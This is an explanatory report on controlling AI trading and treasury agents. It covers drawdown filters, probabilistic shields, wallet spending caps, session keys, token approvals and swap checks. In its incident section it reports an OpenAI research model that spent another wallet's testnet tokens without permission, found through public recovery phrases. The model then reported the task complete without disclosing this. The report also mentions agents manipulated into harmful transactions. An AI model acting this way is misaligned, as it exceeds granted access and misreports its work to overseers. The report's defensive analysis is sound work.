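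Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, proves the general rule for any number of assets. Let V be the portfolio's value, P its peak and D the permitted drawdown. Let u list the amounts invested in each asset, with negative amounts for bets against an asset, and let x list the assets' returns over the next step. The designer specifies a bounded set X of possible returns and a cost rate c for each asset. The next state respects the drawdown limit for every return in X if and only if

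max over x in X of (−u · x) + c · |u| ≤ V − (1 − D)P

The left-hand side is the worst loss plus costs, and the right-hand side is the cushion. In the example, a cost rate of 1% would reduce the largest position from 10 to 2 / 0.21 ≈ 9.5. "If and only if" means that a filter using this test blocks every action that could break the limit and no others. If returns stay in X at every step, the portfolio respects the limit with probability one. These results hold regardless of how likely each return is or whether returns on different days are independent.

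The guarantee can also prevent the agent from recovering its losses. When the cushion reaches zero, the agent cannot take any position that could lose money, so it must hold only cash and the portfolio stays at 90. An agent that always takes the largest permitted position loses its whole cushion after a single worst-case return, whereas one that takes half the permitted position loses half its cushion with each such return and can always invest some amount.

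Adjusting positions to the cushion is still much less restrictive than fixing them in advance. If an agent must always invest the same fraction of its portfolio and keep drawdown below 10% over 252 trading days, Hsieh's formula limits its worst daily loss to 1 − 0.9^(1/252), or about 0.042%. If the worst daily return is −20%, the agent can invest only 0.21% of its portfolio, whereas the cushion rule would let it start with 50%.

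Hsieh proves that, if returns are independent from one step to the next, the best cushion-based strategy has an expected return at least as high as that of any fixed-fraction strategy under the same drawdown limit. In simulations using 2,910 days of returns from a fund of large American companies and a fund of long-term government bonds, the cushion-based strategy had the higher estimated return at every positive drawdown limit tested.

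However, the simulations drew their returns from the same set that defined X, so no simulated portfolio could have broken its limit. The simulations therefore do not test whether X is wide enough to cover future returns. The data begin in 2015, so they omit October 1987, when the S&P 500 index of American shares lost about a fifth of its value in a day.

### Tests in hedging and stock trading

Zhang's filter is part of a system for hedging, or taking positions that offset the risk of existing ones. The system trades instruments linked to the S&P 500 and to the VIX, an index of expected volatility. Its policy learns to reduce the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. The filter then applies barrier conditions and limits the size of each trade, the change from one trade to the next, and how far the portfolio may drift from its target exposure. It also requires each trade to be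 consistent with a set of signals about which direction is profitable.

The proof shows that the barrier conditions hold if the prediction error stays within its bound, the filter uses the margin and the solver finds an action that satisfies every condition. The evidence for better trading results is empirical and comes from a synthetic market. The worst 1–3% of outcomes there were better than with a baseline that used the filter without the learned policy, while typical outcomes were similar. Zhang reports no violations of hard limits when the solver found an action that satisfied them all, but this largely follows from how the filter works, so it is not independent evidence for the filter. When Zhang removed the focus on bad outcomes from the policy's training and kept the filter, the hard limits still held, but the worst losses were larger.

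In Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy first learns to imitate five trading strategies and then improves through simulated trading. The filter uses the permitted drawdown minus the current drawdown as its barrier function, with α = 0.1. It does not assume a fixed worst return. Instead, it estimates one for each stock from the previous 20 days:

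assumed worst return = average return − κ × standard deviation

with κ = 1. This is a mild assumption. If returns followed a normal distribution, a stock would do worse than this on about 16% of days, or roughly one day in six. A diversified portfolio would exceed its combined bound less often because its stocks would have to fall together, but they tend to do just that in a crash. The estimate also becomes more optimistic after a calm month, so the filter permits larger positions just before a sudden fall.

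The low value of α offsets some of this optimism. Since the predicted loss can use at most a tenth of the remaining drawdown allowance, a single day's loss would have to be about ten times the prediction to breach the limit. This buffer is useful, but Orra and colleagues do not prove that the limit will hold.

They tested the agent on historical prices from January 2024 to September 2025. On thirty large American stocks, its maximum drawdown averaged 18.0% with the barrier and 25.9% without it, while total returns were almost the same, at 54.0% and 53.0%. The barrier affects training as well as execution, so this comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from correcting actions during the test. A standard learning agent with no barrier had a smaller drawdown of 16.2% but earned less.

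On Taiwanese stocks, the agent with the barrier had an average maximum drawdown of 28.4%. In a separate experiment on the American stocks, Orra and colleagues tried limits from 5% to 20%. If the Taiwanese test used a limit in that range, the agent exceeded it.

### Shields

A filter that checks only the next state can allow an action that makes a later failure unavoidable. Suppose a treasury has 100,000 USDC and must pay 20,000 in wages on Friday. On Wednesday, the agent proposes to deposit 90,000 in a lending pool that returns money only after a week's notice. The deposit breaks no limit that day, but it leaves only 10,000, so the treasury cannot pay the wages on Friday.

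A shield prevents this by removing actions from which safety cannot be maintained. To build one, the designer works backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks a limit, such as one with unpaid wages.
2. Mark every other state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks no new states.

In every unmarked state, at least one action is certain to lead to another unmarked state. The shield permits only such actions. If the model is correct and the agent starts in an unmarked state, the agent always has a safe action available.

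In a market, this strict rule can exclude too much. Holding any volatile token carries some chance of a large loss, so the shield might force the agent to hold nothing but cash. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Their method first calculates β(s), the lowest probability of disaster that any policy can achieve from state s. For unsafe states, β is 1. For others,

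β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The right values are the smallest that satisfy these equations.

The shield then gives the agent a risk budget, starting at the permitted probability p. Each action uses part of the budget, and what remains must be at least the estimated minimum risk of the next state. Suppose holding a token overnight has a 0.2% chance of taking the treasury below its floor, and the agent can remove the risk by selling in the morning. With p = 1%, the agent can hold the token for five nights, because the total risk, 1 − 0.998⁵, is about 0.996%. After that, it has almost no budget left and nearly always has to sell.

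Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays at or below p for any policy that chooses its action from the current state and remaining budget. The proof requires a finite number of states and known probabilities for everything relevant to safety. The shield must also use an upper estimate of β, because the usual calculation starts at zero and can stop while its estimate is still too low. If the lowest achievable risk in the starting state is above p, no policy can meet the limit.

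The shielded agents stayed within their limits during and after training in several small games and a media-streaming task. The largest test, a version of Pacman, had more than 100,000 states. None of the tests involved a market, where nobody knows the true transition probabilities. If the overnight risk in the treasury example were really 1%, the chance of breaking the floor over five nights would be 4.9%.

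### Limits on expected cost

A shield called ProSh (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025, *PROSH*) needs no model of the environment. A neural network called a cost critic learns to estimate the lowest future cost that can follow each action. The agent has a budget for expected cost. When the policy's proposed choices would exceed it, the shield sometimes substitutes the action with the lowest estimate, often enough to keep the average within the budget. If even that action's estimate exceeds the budget, the shield chooses it every time.

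The resulting guarantee applies to the average over many possible runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an example with a cost limit of 0.5, where the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Its expected cost is exactly 0.5, but some runs exceed the limit. A shield that enforced the limit on every run would have to block one of the two actions entirely.

A limit on expected cost does not cap the loss in any single run. For example, a policy with a 1% chance of losing 50,000 USDC and no other losses satisfies a limit of 500 USDC. If losses cannot be negative, that limit does mean the probability of losing at least 10,000 USDC is at most 500 / 10,000 = 5%.

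ProSh also discounts costs that occur later. With a discount of 1% per step, a loss of 50,000 after 300 steps counts as only about 2,450. The owner of a treasury would probably care as much about a loss next month as about one today, so an owner who uses this kind of limit should check whether the total is discounted.

The guarantee during training depends on the accuracy of the critic, which has to learn from observed costs. This is a serious problem for rare financial disasters. If no lending pool in the training data has failed, the critic has little basis for estimating the cost of depositing money in one.

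A limit on the probability of failure is closer to what most owners want, but it doesn't limit the size of the loss. A portfolio that falls just below its floor and one that loses everything each count as one failure. Neither kind of limit replaces a hard cap on how much the agent can lose.

### When no action is safe

Hsieh's model always has a safe action while the portfolio is at or above its floor, because moving everything to cash loses nothing. After the 40% fall in the earlier example, the cushion is −2. Moving to cash would keep the portfolio at 88, still below the floor, so no action satisfies the test.

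A barrier condition with a small α can become even harder to satisfy outside the safe set. If drawdown exceeds its limit by 2 percentage points, the condition used by Orra and colleagues requires the predicted excess to shrink to 1.8 points at the next step. Holding only cash cannot reduce the excess because cash earns no return. The agent can satisfy the condition only by holding a stock whose assumed worst return is positive. The filter may therefore find no solution, or it may force the agent to buy a stock just because its price has recently been rising.

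Limits can also conflict while the portfolio is still safe. Orra and colleagues' agent can trade only a fixed number of shares of each stock per day, so it may not be able to sell fast enough to satisfy the barrier. In Zhang's design, a trade must agree with the profit signals by at least a set threshold. If the threshold is positive, making no trade also fails this test.

Filters commonly add slack, a variable that allows some violation at a high penalty, so that the barrier condition cannot make the problem unsolvable. The filter then requires h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α)h(sₜ) − ζ, where the slack ζ is zero or positive and kept as small as possible. The resulting action may still break the limit. When ζ is above zero, Zhang's system gives no guarantee for that step. It penalises the policy, records an incident and may freeze position sizes while staff review the limits.

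The owner should choose a fallback in advance, and the right one depends on the action. If the filter cannot approve a payment, sending nothing protects the funds. If it cannot approve a portfolio, it should block trades that add risk and still allow sales that reduce it. Doing nothing can be dangerous if the agent has borrowed money, because a fall in the collateral's price may lead to liquidation. In that case, the owner needs a reserve that the agent can spend only on repaying debt.

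The fallback has to work even when the solver fails. Zhang's design switches to a simpler baseline, but that baseline also solves an optimisation problem. A fixed instruction such as "make no new purchases" would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

Someone must decide how the agent can start trading again, and the agent should not be able to make this decision itself. If the owner resets the peak to 88, the new floor is 79.2, and the agent can lose another 10%. Repeated resets can therefore turn a 10% limit into a much larger total loss.

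### Price gaps and thin markets

A filter acts at intervals, and prices can jump in between. Checking more often reduces the usual price movement between checks, but it may barely reduce a sudden jump, such as one after news that an exchange has failed, so a designer who halves the interval cannot safely halve the assumed worst return. A companion paper, *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (Zhang, 2025), allows for random disturbances and claims only that the system stays in its safe set with high probability.

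A stop-loss order sells an asset once its price falls to a set level, but if the price jumps past that level, the asset sells at whatever price is available. The cushion rule is safer because it limits the position before the jump, but it still depends on the agent being able to change its position at the next step.

That assumption can fail when there are few buyers. If the agent might be unable to sell for three steps, and the price could fall by 20% in each, the total fall could be 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. With a cushion of 2, the agent can then hold only 4.1 units of the asset, rather than the 10 allowed by the one-step calculation.

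Selling can also move the price. Many blockchain exchanges use a pool of two tokens and set the price by keeping the product of the two reserves constant. If each side of the pool is worth 40 units and the agent sells 10 units' worth of the risky token, it receives 40 × 10 / (40 + 10) = 8 before fees. It loses its entire cushion of 2 even though the market price had not moved before the sale. In a pool with 4,000 units on each side, it would lose only about 0.025.

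Hsieh's cost term grows in proportion to the position, so it understates the cost of large trades if the designer sets the rate from small ones. Zhang's simulated market includes costs that rise with trade size, and the filter can limit each order to the available liquidity. But Zhang recommends monitoring some complicated liquidity limits rather than enforcing them, because the filter's formulas for them are approximate, and the published guarantee does not cover them.

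If the filter sells whenever a portfolio approaches its floor, an attacker who can briefly push down the recorded price in a thin market may be able to trigger a sale and buy cheaply. Zhang's analysis excludes adversaries. Like any check made before signing, the filter also cannot cancel a sale that executes at a worse price than predicted, so a contract has to check the result.

### Policies that come to rely on the filter

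When a policy trains with a filter, it may never learn to make safe proposals. In the drawdown example, the filter reduces proposals to invest 20, 50 or 90 units to 10, so they all produce the same return. If the reward depends only on that return, training does not favour the smallest proposal. The policy may then propose investing 90 units when the filter's assumed worst return is wrong, or after someone has switched the filter off. Agents trained with action masks have the same problem when the mask is removed.

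The filter's limit can also become the normal operating level. If a risky asset has a positive expected return after costs, a policy that maximises expected wealth will hold as much of it as the filter allows at the last step, which in Hsieh's framework means using the whole cushion. Any error in the assumed worst return then affects this maximum position, whereas a more cautious policy might have held much less.

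One remedy is to penalise the policy for needing corrections. Orra and colleagues add a small penalty for violating the barrier condition during training. Zhang penalises slack and solver failures, but not corrections that need no slack. A penalty based on the distance between the proposed and corrected actions would encourage the policy to propose safe actions itself, but if the penalty is too large, the policy may avoid useful actions near the limit.

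Owners can also watch how often the filter intervenes. Zhang's system records the proposed action, the corrected action and the limit that caused the change. Zhang suggests an alert if the limits on exposure or trading speed are the tightest constraint more than 60% of the time over a day. A rising rate of corrections may mean that the policy has started to rely on the filter, or that the market has changed since training. To tell which, the owner can simulate the policy on old and recent data with the filter off. If its proposals are unsafe even on the old data, a market change cannot be the whole explanation.

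## Spending limits in wallets and smart accounts

A filter protects funds only if the agent's transactions pass through it. An owner can enforce limits more firmly at the key that signs payments or in the account that holds the funds. Suppose the owner allows the treasury agent to spend 1,000 USDC a day, and the agent tries to pay a supplier 500 USDC. If the payment would take the day's total above the limit, an off-chain signer would not sign it, or a smart account would not execute it.

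### A signer that refuses to sign

In the off-chain design, the agent never holds the key. A separate service on ordinary servers holds it and handles the payment as follows:

1. The agent asks the signer to pay the supplier 500 USDC and identifies itself with a login credential.
2. The signer compares the request with the owner's rules and with its record of what the agent has spent today.
3. If the agent has already spent 600 USDC, this payment would bring the total to 1,100, so the signer refuses. The network ignores payments without a valid signature.
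4. Otherwise, the signer adds 500 to its record and signs. The agent or someone else then sends the signed payment to the network.

Fireblocks, a company that keeps cryptocurrency keys for businesses, offers this design for agents that buy access to web resources. Its agent software has no spending cap of its own. It can check that the agent's vault (the account with its funds) contains enough money, but an agent with a funded vault pays whatever the merchant quotes unless one of the signer's rules forbids it. Fireblocks therefore tells owners to set caps in the signer, where they still apply if an attacker takes over the agent's computer. For small purchases, it suggests a cap of 1 USDC or less per payment, an hourly or daily cap, a list of permitted recipients, and a human approver for large amounts.

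The vault's balance also limits the loss, so Fireblocks recommends keeping only a small working budget there and refilling it on a schedule. Each refill adds to the possible loss. If the owner restores the balance to 1,000 USDC every Monday, a compromised agent can lose 1,000 USDC at once and another 1,000 after each refill.

The blockchain has no record of these limits, so any valid signature from the key can move the whole balance. The owner must therefore trust the service to store the key safely, keep an accurate total of spending and apply the rules. Algithami describes splitting the key among several parties as a way to avoid a single point of compromise. This makes theft harder, but it does not help if all the parties rely on the same faulty rule.

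The owner must also trust whoever can change the rules. Fireblocks recommends requiring two approvers for any change, so that nobody can quietly raise a cap alone or with one stolen login.

### An account that refuses to execute

A smart account moves the check onto the blockchain. Ethereum's *ERC-4337*, the main standard for such accounts on Ethereum, sets out how a payment reaches one:

1. The agent writes a user operation, a message with the payment, the fee it offers and a signature. It sends this to a bundler, a service that collects operations from many users.
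2. The bundler puts the operation into an ordinary transaction addressed to a shared contract, the EntryPoint.
3. The EntryPoint calls the account's validation function. The account checks the signature and can also check the payment against the owner's rules. If it rejects the operation, the EntryPoint does not execute it.
4. If the account accepts, the EntryPoint calls it again to make the payment. The account can repeat its checks at this point and cancel a payment that breaks a rule.

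Every computer that verifies the ledger runs these checks, so neither the agent nor the bundler can skip them. A bundler can still delay or ignore an operation.

An account can exceed its spending limit if it checks its running total during validation but updates it only during execution, because the EntryPoint validates all the operations in a bundle before it executes any of them. If the agent has 1,000 USDC left for the day and submits two payments of 1,000 in the same bundle, both pass validation and 2,000 USDC leaves the account. The account should either update the total during validation or check it again as each payment executes.

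With this design, the owner depends on the code of the account and the EntryPoint rather than on a company's count of spending. A later section discusses how to prove that such code is correct. Whoever holds the owner's key can usually change the limits. If the account is upgradeable, whoever controls the upgrades can remove the limits.

### Session keys

The owner of a smart account should give the agent a session key, which has narrow authority and expires, rather than the main key, whose holder can change the account's rules. The account stores the session key's limits and applies them to every operation signed with that key. A thief who copies the session key can do only what the agent could do.

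ERC-4337 directly supports expiry. When an account validates an operation, it returns the earliest and latest times the operation is valid, and the EntryPoint enforces them. According to Alchemy's *What is account abstraction*, the EntryPoint has run on Ethereum's main network since March 2023. A June 2026 newsletter from the wallet-software company Etherspot reported that the standard had reached final status, meaning that its specification is complete and stable (Alexandra, 2026, *ERC-4337 reaches Final, Starknet private DeFi, Atomic cross-domain proofs, RLUSD goes multichain*).

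An ordinary Ethereum account has one key with complete control and no code of its own. EIP-7702, which Ethereum has supported since an upgrade in May 2025, lets the holder of that key attach smart-account code to the existing address. The account can then have session keys with limits. However, the original key still has complete control, so an agent that holds it can avoid the limits by sending payments that bypass the code or by replacing the code.

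### Modules and permissions

ERC-7579 divides a smart account into replaceable parts known as modules, so that one developer's spending limit can work in another developer's account. Ethereum's *EIP-7579* defines four types:

- A validator checks whether an operation is authorised.
- An executor can start transactions from the account itself.
- A fallback handler adds functions that the account does not otherwise have.
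- A hook runs checks before and after the account acts.

A spending limit in a validator does not cover transactions from an executor, because they do not pass through the validator. A hook can cover both routes, as long as the account runs it on both. Hooks are optional in ERC-7579, so an account can support the standard without having them.

A hook can compare the account before and after a transaction. It might record a balance of 100,000 USDC beforehand and cancel the whole transaction if the balance afterwards is below 99,000. This catches losses even if the payment happens several calls deep in the transaction. OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used contract code, notes that hooks can also prevent the removal of certain permissions. But a malicious or faulty hook can cancel every transaction and lock the owner out, so the owner has to trust its code.

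Modules also create ways to change the limits. Some accounts will install a module if the call comes from the account itself, and according to the standard, such nested calls can bypass stricter controls on installation. An agent allowed to call any address could remove its own cap this way, so the rules should forbid it from calling the account. The rules should also forbid delegatecall, which runs another contract's code with the account's authority and storage, unless the owner has checked that code.

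Products adopted ERC-7579 while it was still a draft, according to a participant in the discussion thread *ERC-7579*. Mishra, Gomes and Forshtat (2026), in *ERC-8286*, propose extending ERC-7579's modules to a possible future version of Ethereum in which the network itself would support smart accounts. That proposal was a draft in June 2026.

*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) covers an earlier step, in which an application asks the wallet for permission to spend. The request names the blockchain, the account that will use the permission, the type of permission and any extra rules, such as an expiry date. The user can approve or reject it. The wallet may return different terms from those requested, so the application has to read the reply. The standard leaves enforcement entirely to the wallet, and a wallet may support expiry for some permissions but not others. ERC-7715 was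 still a draft in April 2026, though wallets had started to use it. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of a permission to spend 10 USDC a day on ether for a month.

*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) is the only one of these standards written specifically for AI agents. It requires each set of limits to specify the agent, the permitted actions and contracts, a maximum value per transaction, and start and end times. A daily cap is optional, and the owner can revoke the permission. The wallet must also look up a risk score for the agent and reject its actions if the score is too high, so the owner has to trust whoever produces the scores. Cronian and Johnson created the standard in March 2026, and it had final status by November. Final status makes the text stable, but it does not certify that any wallet implements the limits correctly.

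### What a rule can restrict

Each call from an Ethereum account has a target address, an amount of ether, and data that specifies a function and its arguments (inputs). To pay a supplier 500 USDC, the account calls the USDC contract's transfer function with the supplier's address and the amount as arguments. The target is the USDC contract, not the supplier, so a rule that checks only the target can't restrict who receives the USDC.

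For the treasury agent, the owner might combine these rules:

| Rule | Setting for the treasury | What it still permits by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted contracts | USDC only | Any function of the USDC contract, with any recipient |
| Permitted functions | Transfer only | A transfer of any amount to anyone |
| Condition on the recipient | One of twelve suppliers | A payment of the wrong amount, or to the wrong supplier |
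| Cap per payment | 500 USDC | Any number of payments |
| Cap per period | 1,000 USDC a day | The same loss again tomorrow |
| Expiry | 30 days | Everything else, until the key expires |

With all six in place, a compromised agent can pay only the twelve suppliers. To receive money, an attacker outside that group would have to control a supplier's address or add another address to the list. The list therefore needs the same protection as the caps, especially since a business regularly has to add suppliers.

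Circle's list of permitted contracts restricts which contracts the agent can call, but not whom the agent can authorise to withdraw tokens. If the owner adds the USDC contract so that the agent can swap tokens, the agent can authorise any address to withdraw USDC. A separate rule on recipients prevents this. If the owner leaves the USDC contract off the list, swaps that need a new authorisation fail, although plain transfers still work. Each list covers only one blockchain, so the owner needs one for every blockchain the agent uses.

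### How much a cap lets out

A spending cap per time window is easy to state but allows more spending than many owners expect. Let C be the cap, W the length of the window, and T the period over which the owner wants to know the largest possible loss.

A rolling window counts everything spent in the last W hours. No stretch of length W can therefore contain more than C. Dividing the period T into stretches of length W gives T/W of them, rounded up, so the total is at most

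C × ⌈T/W⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a cap of 1,000 USDC a day, a compromised agent can spend at most 7,000 in a week.

A fixed window resets at set times, such as midnight. A period that starts partway through one window can overlap an extra window at the end, so the limit becomes

C × (⌈T/W⌉ + 1)

The agent can spend this extra C very quickly. It can spend 1,000 USDC at 23:58 and another 1,000 at 00:01, which is 2,000 in three minutes. Some contracts start a window at the first payment instead of at midnight, but this barely helps. An attacker can start the window with a payment of 1 USDC, then spend 999 just before it ends and 1,000 just afterwards, which is 1,999 in a short time.

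Fixed windows are popular because a contract only needs to store the current total and the time of the last reset. An exact rolling window requires a record of each recent payment, and storage on a blockchain is expensive. A third design starts with an allowance of C and refills it continuously at a rate of C per window, up to a maximum of C. This also requires only two stored numbers, and it limits total spending over a period of length T to C × (1 + T/W), where W is the window length.

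The table compares the worst cases for a cap of 1,000 USDC a day:

| Period | Rolling window | Fixed window | Continuous refill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,007 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 week | 7,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 31,000 | 31,000 |

An owner who can tolerate a loss of only 1,000 USDC in any 24 hours should therefore set a fixed daily cap of 500.

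None of these designs protects the treasury indefinitely. At 1,000 USDC a day, an agent can empty an account of 100,000 in about 100 days without breaking the limit. Adding a cap of 5,000 a month extends this to about 19 months. Anyone who sets custom limits with Circle must set all four caps, from per-transaction to monthly, and no cap may be larger than the next. Circle does not specify whether its windows are fixed or rolling, so a cautious owner should assume they are fixed.

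Circle's default limit is 100 USDC a month. At that rate, emptying the treasury would take more than 80 years. The default would also stop the agent from paying a 500 USDC invoice, so this owner would have to raise it, and the protection would then depend on the new limit.

The size of a loss often depends more on how quickly the owner notices a problem than on how long it would take to empty the account. With a limit of 1,000 USDC a day, an owner who notices after three days and revokes the key immediately loses at most 3,000 USDC if the window is rolling and 4,000 if it is fixed. Revoking a session key requires a transaction, and the agent can keep spending until the network processes it.

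Caps on separate keys also add up, so ten agents that each have a session key capped at 1,000 USDC a day can together spend 10,000 USDC a day from the same account. To prevent this, the owner needs a cap on the whole account. Fireblocks instead recommends a separate vault for each agent, so a compromised agent cannot touch the others' funds.

### Approvals and signed messages

All these calculations assume that the spending limit covers every way money can leave the wallet. A simple cap counts only transfers, but several other actions lead to the same loss.

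The most common way around a spending limit is a token approval, which gives another address permission to withdraw tokens later. Exchanges and lending pools rely on approvals. To swap 500 USDC, for example, the account first approves the exchange's contract for 500, and the contract then withdraws the tokens. An approval moves no tokens, so a cap on transfers counts it as zero. If a manipulated agent approves a malicious contract for 100,000 USDC, that contract can withdraw the entire treasury. The account cannot stop the withdrawal because the malicious contract calls the USDC contract directly, and the account's code never runs. A hook that compares balances also misses the approval, since the balance has not changed yet.

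Circle counts an approval against the agent's spending cap at its full amount when the agent submits it. If the agent approves 1,000 USDC and uses only 100, it has still used 1,000 of its cap, so Circle advises approving only what each recipient needs. The rules do not cancel existing approvals, which the approved address can still use without going through Circle. An owner should therefore cancel old approvals before putting an agent in charge of the account. Revoking the agent's key later does not cancel the approvals it made.

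A signed message can authorise a token transfer without a transaction from the account. Some tokens accept messages that amount to "whoever submits this may move 500 USDC from my account to this address before Friday". The agent signs the message, and someone else submits it later. Fireblocks' agents pay this way. The agent gets a signature from the signer, and a service working for the merchant submits the payment and covers the network fee.

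An off-chain signer can handle signed messages well, because it produces every signature and can add the amount to its total before signing. It should count the amount then, rather than when the payment arrives, and each message should expire soon after signing. Otherwise, unused messages can accumulate, and their recipients can collect the money as soon as the owner refills the vault. Fireblocks recommends comparing the payments an agent signed with those that reached the blockchain, which would reveal any still outstanding.

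Spending through signed messages is harder for smart accounts to limit. To check whether a smart account has authorised a message, a token contract calls the account, which can pass the check to a validator. ERC-7579 forbids the validator from changing stored data during the check, so it cannot add the payment to a running total. The validator also receives only a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the amount. The safest rule is to refuse all signed messages from session keys, even though this rules out some payment services.

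### Fees, prices and units

Money can also leave the account through network fees. Under ERC-4337, the agent chooses the fee it offers, and the account must pay it to the bundler unless a sponsor does. An attacker who controls the agent could offer very high fees to a colluding bundler without making any payments that count toward the cap. A session key therefore needs a limit on fees, or a sponsor that refuses to pay excessive ones.

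A cap in dollars needs a price for each token. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and a token is worth $2, but the price source reports $0.02. The agent can then send 50,000 tokens worth $100,000. A new or rarely traded token may have no reliable price. The owner can avoid the problem by capping each token in its own units and forbidding transfers of any token without a cap. Circle's caps count only USDC and its euro token, EURC, so an owner who keeps other tokens in the wallet needs other rules to protect them. Even with a correct price, a swap can lose money at a bad exchange rate, which the next section covers.

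A unit error can disable a cap completely. On Ethereum, the USDC contract records amounts in millionths of a token, so 1,000 USDC is 1,000,000,000 units. Ether is measured in wei, with 10¹⁸ wei to one ether. If someone converts a cap of 1,000 USDC with ether's 18 decimal places, the result is 10²¹ units, or 10¹⁵ USDC, which no payment will ever reach.

ERC-8196 allows a similar mistake. It expresses its caps in wei, but a USDC payment normally sends no ether and puts the amount in the call's data. If a wallet compares only the ether amount with the cap, it will count a payment of 100,000 USDC as zero. Cronian and Johnson do not specify how a wallet should convert token amounts, so each developer has to decide.

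An owner can find many such errors by trying one payment just below the cap and one just above it. Circle's limits do not apply on test networks, so its customers have to run this test with real money, starting with a very low cap.

### Three incidents

Lobstar Wilde made its oversized transfer in February 2026. An outsider conjectured that the agent had misplaced a decimal point. A cap per payment would have blocked the transfer whatever the cause, provided that the cap covered the token involved and used the correct units. If the agent did make a decimal error, the cap would have needed an independent source for the token's decimal places, because relying on the agent's conversion would have repeated the mistake.

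The cause of the Bankr theft in May 2026 is also disputed. Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing instructions in plain language, and it creates a wallet for every X account that contacts its bot. Bitcoinist (2026) reported that the company wrote on X on 19 May that an attacker had accessed 14 of these wallets. Bankr suspended transactions and promised to reimburse users. The total loss was unconfirmed, but some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet.

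Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had manipulated the AI agent by exploiting the trust between Bankr's bot and Grok, another company's chatbot, to get unauthorised transactions approved. But Austen Allred, one of the victims, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, which suggests that the attacker obtained the keys another way. Bankr said malicious software on users' devices might be responsible.

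How much a spending limit would have helped depends on which explanation of the loss is right. If the attacker manipulated the agent, a fixed cap of $1,000 a day on each wallet would have limited the immediate loss to $2,000 per wallet, or $28,000 in total. The cap would have had to cover ether, which is what Allred lost. If the attacker stole the wallets' main keys, caps in an off-chain signer would have made no difference, because the thief could sign without it. Smart accounts would have helped only if the stolen keys were session keys.

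The third incident caused almost no financial loss but exposed a more basic weakness. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading program and run its contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have no real value. Running the contracts required a small fee in test tokens. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it found. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model first tried and failed to get free test tokens.

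The model then wrote a program that derived wallet addresses from publicly known recovery phrases, which are lists of words that can regenerate a wallet's keys. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the program checked 362 addresses before it found one with enough tokens, and the model spent from it. According to its reasoning log, the model considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no real-world value. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* adds that the model had described the funds as effectively abandoned. The model reported the task as complete without mentioning the other wallet. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs, and disclosed it in October.

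A cap on the agent's own wallet would not have prevented this, because the agent had no wallet of its own. A spending limit applies to a particular key or account, so an agent that can access another key can spend under that key's limits instead, if it has any. In a business, the other key might be in a backup file, a colleague's message or an old project's settings.

OpenAI responded by blocking live internet access in similar tests and alerting security staff if a model goes online without permission. A treasury agent needs some outside access, so its owner cannot block all of it. Besides keeping the main key out of the agent's reach, the owner can remove other keys from the agent's computer and let the agent connect only to the services it needs. If the agent finds a forgotten key, it then cannot use it to send a payment directly, but it could still send one through a permitted service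 that forwards messages.

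## Limits on trading losses

A cap on payments does not limit what an agent can lose by trading. Suppose the treasury's smart account lets the agent swap USDC and a few other approved tokens but blocks every transfer to an outside address. Each swap sends tokens to an exchange and brings other tokens back, so the payment total stays at zero. Without a price check, the agent can exchange 100,000 USDC for tokens worth a fraction of that.

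### How swaps can empty an account

Anyone can open an exchange pool by depositing two tokens. Suppose an attacker deposits 10,000 USDC and 10,000 units of an approved token that trades elsewhere at $1. If a constant-product pool holds x USDC and y tokens, a swap of q USDC returns, before fees,

received = y × q / (x + q)

If the agent swaps the whole treasury, it receives 10,000 × 100,000 / 110,000 = 9,091 tokens, and the treasury has lost about 91% of its value. The attacker, as the pool's only depositor, then withdraws the 110,000 USDC.

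Enzyme makes software for running investment funds on blockchains. An older version of Enzyme's *Known Risks & Mitigations* describes a fund manager doing much the same thing by routing a trade through a pool that only the manager supplies. A list of approved pools blocks this route, but the agent can still get a bad price in a genuine pool by placing an order that is too large for that pool.

### Checking the result inside the transaction

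A hook in the account can compare balances before and after a swap. The transaction is atomic, so if a condition fails, the network discards every change the transaction made, including the swap. No other transaction can run between the swap and the check. The account still pays the network fee for a failed attempt.

The most common condition is a minimum amount received. *The Walls Have Ears* (*The Walls Have Ears* (2025)) gives it in this form:

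received ≥ (1 − τ) × quote

where the quote is the amount the trader expects and τ is the tolerance. With a quote of 10,000 tokens and a tolerance of 1%, the swap must return at least 9,900. The exchange enforces the minimum, but whoever writes the transaction chooses it. In several of Ghosh's scripted attacks, the misled agent set it to zero. Software outside the agent should therefore calculate the minimum. It should not take the quote from the pool at the moment of execution, because an attacker may already have moved that price.

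A reference-price check uses an oracle instead. If the account sells an amount a at reference price Pₐ and receives an amount b of a token with reference price P_b, the contract requires

b × P_b ≥ (1 − δ) × a × Pₐ

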